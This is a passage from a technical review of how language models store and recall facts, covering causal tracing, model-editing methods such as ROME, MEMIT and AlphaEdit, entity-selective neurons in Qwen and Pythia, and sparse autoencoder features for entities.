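Across these tasks and methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most with fact forcing, the task most like it. Knowing which layers carried a fact gave almost no help in choosing where to erase it.

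### Why edits work elsewhere

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose five early layers each add 1 point to the score of "Seattle", and an edit to a sixth layer adds 10 points to "Paris". The model answers "Paris", although the five layers still add their points to "Seattle". They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". This agrees with the conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. It would also mean that a successful edit shows only where someone can write a fact, and that rewriting a fact need not delete it, whereas subtracting a term from a plain-sum memory does.

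They add that tracing and editing may test different things. Tracing finds the activations that carry information. The vector at layer 15 contains everything the earlier layers have added, so restoring it can bring back "Seattle" even if layer 15's own weights contribute nothing.

Hochman and colleagues offer another explanation, based on their search, mentioned earlier, for small sets of layers that are enough to recall a fact. For each of 2,000 CounterFact facts per model, it worked like this:

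1. They found the earliest layer after which "Angela Merkel" needed no more processing. To test a layer, they copied its vectors for the name into all later layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average this point came at layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.
2. Starting from the name's initial vectors, they jumped as far ahead as they could without losing the answer. The skipped layers held vectors for Bill Gates. In one illustration, a jump to layer 5 failed and a jump to layer 4 worked.
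3. They repeated the jumps from each layer they reached until the name's vectors were sufficient. The layers where they landed formed the path.
4. To look for a second path, they repeated the search but let it end at any layer.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
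| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |

The lengths include the initial vectors as a step, so a typical first path has about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Two-thirds of Llama's first paths are the first few layers in a row. Some of those layers may only combine the tokens of the name or put the information into a usable form, so the length of a path does not measure how many places store the fact.

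For about a third of the facts, the early part of one path also worked with the later part of the other. There may be many more paths, because the search did not cover every combination of layers. It is unclear whether the models use the second paths when nobody intervenes.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit succeeds when it changes a stage of processing that the model needs, whether or not that stage stores the fact, but they did not test this with edits. Hase and colleagues' results count somewhat against it. ROME worked even at layer 25 of 28 in GPT-J, while in Llama and Qwen a name usually needs no processing after the first quarter of the layers. If GPT-J is similar, edits also succeed at stages the model doesn't need, which fits the override explanation better. A direct test would edit each fact at layers the model needs for that fact and at layers it doesn't, then compare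 the results.

These experiments test layers rather than individual neurons, so a five-layer path in Llama could depend on five dedicated MLP neurons or on all 71,680 in those layers.

### Self-repair

Switching off a component can make it look less important than it normally is, because other parts of the model compensate for its loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the end of the prompt with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer's score.

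Removing an attention layer often made a later one contribute more. It also made late MLP blocks, which normally push the top answer's score down, push it down less. In the middle layers, these two effects together made up for about 70% of the lost score. If an attention layer adds 3 points to "Dublin", removing it might lower the final score by only 0.9.

Only the first of these reactions is a backup. At layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from MLP blocks suppressing the answer less, so strong compensation does not prove that the model holds a second copy of the fact. The finding also concerns attention at the end of the prompt, not the MLP blocks that ROME edits at the subject's name. The second paths reported by Hochman and colleagues are better evidence of redundancy there.

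Neighbouring layers can partly cancel each other even in an undisturbed model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous one wrote, and the reversal grows with the strength of the earlier layer's output. Removing a layer therefore also removes some of the next layer's correction, which makes the loss look smaller. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2.

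### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts thousands together and divides the change among several layers. If the columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and their target values, each layer changes by

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

a form given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains the main difference: ROME insists that the new key produce exactly the new value, while MEMIT accepts small errors on the new facts in return for less damage to the old ones.

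*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a restriction. It collects a sample of keys $K_0$ for knowledge that should stay the same, finds the directions these keys hardly use, and builds a matrix $P$ that keeps only those directions. For any key $k$ in the sample, $Pk$ is zero, so

$$(W + \Delta P)k = Wk$$

and the edit has no effect. The guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and it needs directions that ordinary text leaves almost unused.

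How well these methods work also depends on the model's design. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 edits in each of several models. AlphaEdit succeeded on 99.8% of CounterFact prompts in Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, which probably distorts the value the editor calculated. This failure is unrelated to how many neurons store a fact.

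### Paraphrases and neighbouring facts

How well edits hold up when prompts are reworded depends on the test. In Suresh and Hariharan's experiment on Llama 3 8B, the model rated the new answer as more likely than the old one for 93.4% of CounterFact paraphrases. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) required the new answer to be the model's top choice. After 1,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with an improved version of MEMIT, it was the top choice for 98.8% of the original prompts but only 54.4% of the paraphrases. On ZsRE, a set of ordinary questions, it was the top choice for 89.1% of the paraphrases.

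Part of the weakness comes from the key, which is the neurons' activations at the subject's name. CounterFact places unrelated text before its paraphrases, which changes the key and can reduce $s$. But in a left-to-right model, words after the name cannot affect the key. Two prompts that differ only after "The Space Needle" therefore produce the same key and receive the whole edit. Any failure on such prompts must arise later, in how the model uses the new value, and spreading the fact over more or fewer neurons in the edited layer would not fix it.

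Distributed storage better explains damage to similar subjects. The names of two physicists activate many of the same neurons, so editing a fact about one also affects the other. If each physicist had a dedicated neuron, $s$ would be zero for the other. Even with AlphaEdit's protection, Llama 3 8B preferred the right answer for 69.0% of similar subjects after 2,000 edits, down from 89.5%.

Making several edits to one subject causes a different problem. ROME's key represents the subject, not the type of fact, so Pierre Curie's profession and birthplace have the same key. A second edit must fit both new facts into one value, or it will overwrite the first. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) presents a method designed for repeated edits of this kind, but its overall score on Llama 3.1 8B was only 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.

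### Implied facts

A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also place it in France. ROME searches only for a value that makes the model output "Paris", so the model will place the Space Needle in France only if its later layers derive this from the edited value. A fact and its reverse also need separate edits. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives the example of "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook".

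Distributed storage is not the main cause here, because even if every association had its own neuron, changing the one for Tim Cook would not change the one for Apple. The order of the layers may add to the difficulty. If a question describes the Space Needle without naming it, the model may not identify it until after the edited layer has run.

Training the model to reason with the new information seems to help. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) places new facts in stories and trains the model on questions that take several steps to answer. On MQuAKE-CF, which tests the consequences of edits, this method did better than the alternatives tested. It lost a modest amount of accuracy on earlier edits as new batches arrived. The training is broader than ROME's edits and lacks the precise control over one layer that made ROME attractive.

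### Thousands of edits

Early editors lost facts as edits accumulated. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT forgot almost three times fewer earlier edits than ROME, but that both increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts. AlphaEdit lasts longer without solving the problem. Suresh and Hariharan added CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches and obtained these percentages:

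| Edits | Success on the original prompt | Success on paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 60.8 | 52.9 |

Each score compares two answers, so random guessing gets about 50%. After 5,000 edits, the model seems to have lost the old facts as well as the new ones. The partial recovery by 10,000 edits is unexplained. The edited models also produced incoherent text, possibly because of a fault in the released code, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

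When Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits. When they calculated all the changes together, the model still worked after 10,000 edits. The same layers can evidently hold the edits, so the model probably did not run out of room for new facts, and the order of the calculation must matter.

Each new edit slightly changes the outputs for earlier keys. The simplest methods do not correct for this, and Liu and colleagues proved that the size of the edited weights can then grow in proportion to the number of edits. If the method also protects earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does, growth is at most logarithmic. Liu and colleagues' method keeps a running summary of all the keys and corrects the whole solution at each step. When layers are edited independently, it gives the same weights as making all the edits in one large batch,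 and the size of the weights stays within a fixed limit.

With this method, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer on 91.3% of CounterFact prompts after 10,000 single edits. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% after the first 1,000 edits to 70.5% after all 10,000. The edits interfere with each other because storage is distributed. Changes to separate dedicated neurons would not interfere, whatever order they were made in. But the collapse is caused by an editing procedure that lets the interference build up.

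*More Edits, More Stable* (2026) tests its editor on up to 2 million edits and reports that several earlier editors scored near zero on Mistral-7B after far fewer edits. *HiEdit* (2026) learns to choose different layers for different facts. In examples from Llama 3 8B, it retained both early and recent edits after 20,000 edits, while other methods often lost the early ones. Choosing layers for each fact may therefore be useful, even though causal tracing is a poor way to choose them.

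### After fine-tuning

Further training removes edited facts more easily than facts the model learned originally. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), models fine-tuned on various tasks kept about 80% of their original facts and a smaller share of the edited ones. ROME and MEMIT edits were among the least durable.

Redundancy could explain the difference. An original fact may have a second path through other layers, while an edit depends on the few layers it changes. MEMIT divides one change among several layers instead of making independent copies, so damage to any of those layers can weaken the edit. In the same experiments, MEMIT edits survived less well than ROME edits, although MEMIT was also inserting ten facts at once. Nobody has yet shown that adding independent copies would make an edit last.

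*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) suggests that because AlphaEdit writes edits into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, fine-tuning can overwrite them with little effect on anything else. It also reports that fine-tuning all the weights removed many more edits than methods such as LoRA, which train a small set of added weights. Fine-tuning can occasionally make edits more successful. After 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT2-XL, full fine-tuning on unrelated data raised the success rate by 3.37 percentage points, so some edits that seemed to have failed must have been close to working.

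Fine-tuning can also change the parts of the model that use an edited layer. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked which components mattered for a task during training. The important attention components changed a great deal, while the important MLP components stayed relatively stable. An edit could therefore remain in an MLP block but stop working because attention no longer passes its result on in the same way. An engineer who fine-tunes an edited model needs to retest the edits, even if the edited weights have barely changed.

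## Neurons that respond to one named entity

ROME identifies the Space Needle by the activations of thousands of neurons at the last token of its name. A model could also have a single neuron that activates for the Space Needle and almost nothing else. Researchers who studied in detail how one model looks up athletes' sports found a diffuse computation instead of such single neurons. A later search in a different model found neurons that come close to being this selective for many famous people and places.

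### Athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

The earlier attempt is *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They studied the open language model Pythia 2.8B and chose 1,500 athletes for whom it gave the correct sport (baseball, basketball or American football) a probability above 50%. Sports suited the study because a first name or surname alone is seldom enough to identify the athlete's sport. For example, Michael Jordan played basketball, but other athletes named Michael or Jordan may not have.

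The team first narrowed down where the lookup happens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. The MLP blocks in layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear formula can read the sport with about 90% accuracy. One attention head in layer 16 is mainly responsible for extracting the sport from that vector. When the team replaced the rest of the computation from that layer onwards with a linear formula based on the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The team still had to explain the five MLP blocks.

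The simplest explanation is that a single neuron checks for both parts of the name:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{Michael} + \text{Jordan} - 1)$$

"Michael" and "Jordan" each count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The neuron outputs 1 only when both are present, so it outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith. One such neuron per athlete would use a lot of neurons, so Nanda and colleagues tested a version in which each neuron responds to several athletes, and each athlete's neurons output all the facts the model stores about that person.

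Cutting the connections between pairs of blocks made the model worse at naming sports, especially when the connection started at layer 2. This suggests that at least some of the five blocks use each other's results instead of all working directly from the name.

If certain neurons recognise an athlete, they should also matter for every fact about that athlete. To test this, the team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his team and shirt number. They set each neuron in layers 2 to 6, one at a time, to its average activation and measured the effect on each fact. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost unrelated to its effect on another. The one moderate correlation was between the year Jordan entered the NBA and the year of an Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. A neuron that recognised Jordan and supported all nine facts would probably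 have stood out in this test, unless it was in layer 0 or 1 or the model had a backup for it.

The last test asked whether the neurons that pass the sport on to the attention head combine the two names themselves. It used a quantity called the non-linear excess:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{everyone else})$$

Here $E$ is an average activation. A neuron with averages of 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an excess of 1. A neuron that adds up the evidence from each name might have averages of 2, 1, 1 and 0, and so an excess of 0. A neuron's own non-linear step produced a median of only about 23% of its excess. The rest was already in its input, so earlier layers must have started combining the names.

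The team's second hypothesis was that early blocks scramble each name into a unique code, which later blocks look up. Scrambling would solve a problem with two-token names. The input to layer 2 is roughly a vector for the first name plus a vector for the surname, so the inputs for "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" have about the same sum as those for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A neuron that fires for both real players must therefore fire for at least one of the invented ones.

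The evidence for this hypothesis was mixed. The blocks did break up much of the additive structure. But if the code were purely scrambled, the sport would be unreadable until the lookup began. Instead, it became gradually easier to read from layer to layer. The blocks also produced stronger outputs for known athletes than for made-up combinations of names, which scrambling alone would not do. Nanda and colleagues thought a partial version of the hypothesis might be true but found it extremely hard to disprove.

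One neuron in layer 5 did have a clear role. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89.3% of the time. Fixing its activation at the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to the typical probability of "baseball" falling from about 85% to 75%. But the neuron responded to baseball players in general, not to one named player, and it also responded to the word "External" in "External links" on Wikipedia.

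Nanda and colleagues judged that they had mostly failed to reverse-engineer how the model looks up an athlete's sport. They suspect that memorised facts have little interpretable structure. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help predict George Brett's sport, so training has to fit each pair separately, and nothing in particular pushes it towards a solution that people can read. This explanation is plausible for one kind of fact in one model, but it doesn't rule out a readable arrangement for other facts or in other models.

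### The search for entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues looked for neurons tied to an entity instead of a fact. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B and took 200 popular entities from PopQA, a collection of questions about people, places, films and other subjects. For each entity they wrote prompts that change the topic but keep the name, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the last token of the name and converted it to $z$, the number of standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron then received a stability score:

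$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell, a name that alludes to the grandmother cells of neuroscience.

A neuron with $z$ values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 100. A neuron with values of 0 and 20 has the same mean but scores only 10. A neuron that barely responds to the name can also score high by coincidence. For example, values of 2.00 and 2.02 give a score of about 404. Yona and colleagues used only two prompts per entity, and the model has over half a million neurons, so some candidates may be flukes. Most are probably not, because the same search in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, found the same neuron for 190 of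 the 200 entities.

In the original model, 99% of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 0 to 5 out of 28. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", which are also ordinary words.

The score does not compare the entity with other entities, so a neuron that responds to every president could in principle be the top neuron for each of them. But the 200 entities had 197 different top neurons. Three were shared, by Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the search measures activations at that word, so these neurons may respond to the word more than to the entity. That can't be true of every top neuron, since Mexico and New Mexico had different ones.

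Other tests also suggest that the neurons respond to more than a string of letters. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. "FBI" and the bureau's full name shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several scripts. The tests cover only a few names, but a neuron that detected one sequence of tokens would not have responded to these different forms.

### Suppressing a cell

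To test whether these neurons affect recall, the researchers multiplied a neuron's activation by a number $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to −3. They scored recall using the log-probabilities of the right answers, with the model's performance on unfamiliar names as a baseline. At −3, the score for facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for facts about Trump fell only to 0.996. The model could still continue the prompt fluently, so the intervention had not simply broken it.

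A multiplier of −3 does more than switch the neuron off. If the neuron normally adds $a v$ to the residual stream, a multiplier of 0 removes that vector, while a multiplier of −3 removes it and then subtracts it three more times. Suppose the neuron contributes 3 points to the model's recognition of Obama, other neurons contribute 7, and recognition requires 5. With the neuron off, the total is 7 and the model still recognises him. At −3, the total is −2 and it doesn't. The model can therefore fail this test even if it can recognise Obama without the neuron.

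Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways an intervention can do damage. Deletion removes information that the model was using, while spoofing inserts misleading information. They replaced the outputs of attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small with the constants that did the least harm. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, this did 11% as much damage as zeroing for the median component, so most of the damage from zeroing was spoofing. They did not study sign reversal, but it should cause even more spoofing, because it writes the opposite of the usual signal. The method also mattered for Pythia's baseball neuron, where setting the neuron to its average raised the loss by 0.117 and setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.392.

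Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed the suppression test because suppressing them substantially reduced recall of the entity while the model otherwise kept working. The test shows that one early neuron strongly and fairly selectively influences recall of each of these entities, but it is weaker evidence that the model needs that neuron. The neurons for some famous entities failed, including those for China, Italy and Muhammad Ali.

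### Activating a cell without the name

A second experiment tested sufficiency, using two questions for each of the 131 entities. For 109 of the 262 questions, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions when the name was present. The researchers kept these 109 questions and replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They then gave X the average vector of many entities and set one entity's cell to a chosen strength.

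| What the model received at X | Questions with a right answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the right cell | 63.3% |

This is about 69 questions, compared with two for each control. A single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities, and adding more of the highest-scoring neurons raised this only to 42.

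The 63.3% is far above the controls, but it is probably inflated, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, from 1 to 200, and reported the best. A strength of 200 moves the cell 200 times as far from its average value as the entity's real name does. Choosing the best of nine cannot explain most of the effect, since nine independent tries with a 1.8% chance each would succeed only about 15% of the time. Still, a single strength, fixed in advance for all entities, would give a fairer figure.

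The average vector also contributes by encoding that X is an entity of some sort, so the cell only has to indicate which one. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cell could produce an answer from an otherwise empty state.

Under this scoring, an Obama cell that made "Michelle", "Hawaii" and "Democratic" all more likely could put the right word in the top five even if the model didn't use the question. To rule this out, an experimenter could check whether "Michelle" ranks above "Hawaii" for the question about Obama's spouse and below it for the question about his birthplace.

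### Weaker results in other models

Qwen2.5-7B gave the clearest results of the seven models tested. In its instruction-tuned version, 123 cells passed the suppression test, but the two models are too closely related for this to count as independent confirmation. Results were weaker in the newer Qwen3-8B, where the comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy, so the researchers presented London and Paris instead, which separated more cleanly.

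The next table compares Qwen2.5-7B with four models from other families. Here, an entity passed the injection test if the right answer regained at least 30% of its normal probability and clearly beat the controls. The count for Qwen2.5-7B differs from its count under the top-five test because the standard is different.

| Model | Passed suppression, out of 200 | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
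| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo-7B does well on the second test, but suppressing its Obama neuron also impaired its recall of facts about Trump. In these four families, the candidate neurons were usually deeper and more widely spread across layers. Only 30% to 50% of the spelling variants, acronyms and translations led to the same neuron. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen stands out, but nobody has tested this.

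Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the evidence covers only famous entities, and coverage was better for the more popular ones. Based on the counting argument, this may be because layers 0 to 5 contain only 113,664 neurons, which may be too few for each name the model recognises to have its own.

The results therefore don't contradict *Fact Finding*. Pythia may have no entity cells, or may have them only for people more famous than most of the 1,500 athletes. The two projects also addressed different questions, and a neuron that identifies Michael Jordan could exist alongside a distributed computation that determines his sport.

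### Access to an entity and storage of its facts

A neuron that restores answers about Obama need not store the facts in those answers. For every question, it adds the same vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. This vector may contain the facts, with a part for Michelle, a part for Hawaii and so on, and later attention heads may pick out the part needed to answer the question. Or the vector may only identify Obama, and neurons in later layers may respond by adding facts stored elsewhere in the model. In both cases, suppression should remove the answers and injection should restore them, so neither experiment can distinguish the two.

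Yona and colleagues favour the access interpretation, and work on older models supports them. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues traced recall through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They took the 50 tokens that scored highest for the vector at the end of a subject's name and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, mainly because of early MLP blocks. For "Joe Montana", the top tokens in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". Attention heads in the upper layers then extracted the requested attribute, and these heads often stored links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Much of the information in these models therefore arrives over many layers, and some of it is in the attention weights, so a single early neuron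 could start recall but could not contain all the information.

There is also some evidence against a separate step of identifying the entity. Hochman and colleagues, who found redundant layer paths for the same fact, checked whether the model forms an explicit representation of a name along those paths. They copied the name's vector from each layer on a path into a prompt meant to make the model write the entity's full name. The model produced the name from at least one layer on only 12.9% of the first paths in Llama 3.1 8B and 9.1% in Qwen3 8B. Recall evidently doesn't require a representation of the entity that this method can detect. But entity cells had weaker effects in both models, and a vector might carry Angela Merkel's identity to later layers without making the model write her name.

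A more direct test in Qwen2.5-7B would activate the Obama cell at X and disable the later MLP blocks at that position. If the model still gave the answers, they would have to come from the cell's own vector or from the attention heads that read it. If it no longer gave them, the later blocks would be the more likely source, unless disabling them had just made the vector unreadable.

Raising or lowering the Obama cell's activation affects everything the cell supports, so it cannot change the model's answer about Obama's spouse without also affecting its answer about his birthplace. When Yona and colleagues tried to change the spouse in a single case study, they used the cell to choose where to intervene, but they had to optimise a whole vector at that layer rather than adjust one neuron. They rewarded the new name and penalised changes to six other facts, much as ROME searches for a new value.

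Suppressing an access cell is a risky way to delete facts from a model. The model could appear to have lost its facts about Obama while later layers still hold them, and a question about "the 44th president" might reach them without activating the cell. An auditor can use a cell to show that a model recognises a person, but not to find out which facts it stores about them. Failing to find a cell doesn't show that the model lacks such facts, since even in Qwen2.5-7B, 69 of the 200 famous entities had no cell that passed the suppression test.

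## Sparse autoencoder features for facts and entities

A person or place without its own neuron may still have its own direction in activation space. Researchers look for such directions by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), and have found some that respond to a single landmark or scientist. But the directions they find vary with the size of the SAE, and some may look dedicated to one entity because of how the SAE is trained.

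### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE takes a vector of activations $x$ from one place in a language model and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a dictionary of directions. Its encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in those proportions:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The dictionary usually has many more features than $x$ has entries. Training uses activations recorded while the model reads a large amount of text, and minimises the average of

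$$\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\, \|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this loss to train SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

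The toy network that packed five features into two dimensions shows why this can work. Each dimension responds to several features, but an SAE can point one unit at each corner of the pentagon and set every $b_i$ to −0.31. When one feature is active at full strength, its own unit receives 1, the two neighbouring units receive 0.31, and the other two receive a negative number. Adding $b_i$ and applying the ReLU then leaves only that feature's unit active.

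This fails if two features whose corners are not neighbours are active together. Their sum points exactly at the corner between them, with a strength of 0.62, so the SAE shows a feature as active when it was not. The penalty favours this mistake because, with directions of length 1, the middle feature rebuilds the vector perfectly with a penalty of 0.62, while the true pair has a penalty of 2.

### A feature spread over many neurons

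Having a dedicated feature is a weaker condition than having a dedicated neuron, because two facts can have separate directions while sharing all their neurons. Removing a feature means subtracting $f_i d_i$, its activation times its decoder direction, which usually changes most of the neurons slightly.

An SAE describes activations, so it can show that the model has retrieved a fact by a certain token without showing which weights store the association. Suppose the name "Michael Jordan" activates a feature for basketball. Other basketball players' names activate it too, so the feature isn't dedicated to him. The association particular to him is the link from his name to the feature, and the weights of earlier layers store that link.

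### Features compared with knowledge neurons

The most direct comparison of SAE features and neurons is in *The Knowledge Microscope* by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), who used the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and a public collection of SAEs for them. For each fact, they selected the features that were at least 30% as active as the strongest one. They set these to zero, rebuilt the activations from the remaining features and put the result back into the model. For comparison, they found knowledge neurons with a version of integrated gradients and zeroed those directly.

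| Unit removed | Fall in the right answer's probability | Interpretability score |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the residual stream | about 85% | about 0.6 |
| Features of the MLP activations | about 77% | about 0.6 |
| Knowledge neurons | about 45% | about 0.15 |

The interpretability score measures how well another language model predicts a unit's activation on six new facts after seeing examples. Removing only the most active residual-stream feature lowered the answer's probability by about 60%, three times as much as removing one neuron.

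The gap in influence between features and neurons is probably smaller than it looks. A rebuilt vector differs from the original even when no feature is removed, and this error affects only the features' measured influence. Substituting the rebuilt vector with every feature left on would show how much of the fall the error causes. The residual stream also contains the output of all earlier layers, so features of the MLP activations are a fairer match for MLP neurons. These features still had far more influence than the neurons.

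To test selectivity, Chen and colleagues chose five relations, such as official language and employer, and recorded the activity of the features and neurons associated with them while the model read 2,591 facts. They varied the share of facts that involved these relations from 0% to 100%. The features were nearly inactive at 0% and became steadily more active as the share rose, while the neurons were already active at 0% and changed little between 60% and 100%. This is good evidence that the features respond less to unrelated facts than the neurons do, but the test does not distinguish a feature for official languages in general from one for the official language of a single country.

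### Erasing private facts with FeatureEdit

Zeroing a feature does not permanently change the model, because the feature exists only in the SAE. Chen and colleagues devised FeatureEdit to change the model's weights instead. For each chosen feature, the method finds the entries of the decoder direction that are larger than 0.1 in absolute value and zeroes the corresponding weights in the MLP's output matrix.

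They tested it by fine-tuning the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as a person's social security number, each phrased in six ways. Then they tried to erase the facts again. The scores are approximate:

| | FeatureEdit | Knowledge neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Original question no longer answered | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Rephrased question no longer answered | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated questions answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
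| Change in perplexity | 10% | 30% |

The result for rephrased questions matters most, since that is where deleting knowledge neurons tends to fail. The models still revealed the secret in response to about three in ten rephrased questions. They had learned these facts just before the test, and facts from their original training might be harder to remove. None of the four measures shows whether the information returns after further training. Chen and colleagues call their method of mapping features back to weights suboptimal.

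### A landmark and an invented basketball player

Some features correspond closely to a single entity. One of the 34 million features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge, and it also responds to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Its weaker activations include those on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature resembles the grandmother cell that Bowers defended. It represents the bridge rather than any one fact about it, so removing it could affect the model's answers about the bridge's colour, length and location.

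Other features are about entities in general. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that show whether a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Each feature's score was the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown ones, or the reverse. They then ranked the features by their lowest score across the four types and picked those at the top.

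In the 2-billion-parameter model, one known-entity feature is active for LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*, and one unknown-entity feature is active for the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented title "20 Angry Men". Ferrando and colleagues checked the features on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active for these songs more often, and the known-entity features less often.

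They then added these directions to the activations of the chat version of the model, which sometimes declines to answer when it lacks information. With the unknown-entity direction added, the model refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The added vectors were about twice as long as the model's own activations, which is a large intervention, but ten random features added at the same strength served as a control.

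A test of necessity supports the result. For every weight matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream, Ferrando and colleagues removed the part of its output along the unknown-entity direction $d$:

$$W' = (I - d\,d^\top)\,W$$

where $d$ has length 1. The edited model refused far less often. This formula resembles the one for erasing a fact by its key, but removes an output direction instead of an input direction. It also shows that engineers can build the removal of a feature into the weights. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

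The directions seem to work partly through attention. Adding the unknown-entity direction made later attention heads, including those that normally extract facts about the entity, attend less to its name. The model can then fail to answer even though the weights that store the facts are unchanged, so a refusal is poor evidence that the facts have been deleted.

None of these experiments isolates a feature for one fact about one entity. Such a feature would have to be active for the Golden Gate Bridge's location but not its colour, and removing it would have to change only the answer about location. This is hard to test in a prompt such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is located in", where the name comes before the words that specify the fact.

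### Features that change with the dictionary

Whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a separate feature for Einstein can depend on the size of its dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) compares SAEs of different sizes, mostly on GPT-2 Small. As the dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. The paper cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, which became three features in a larger SAE.

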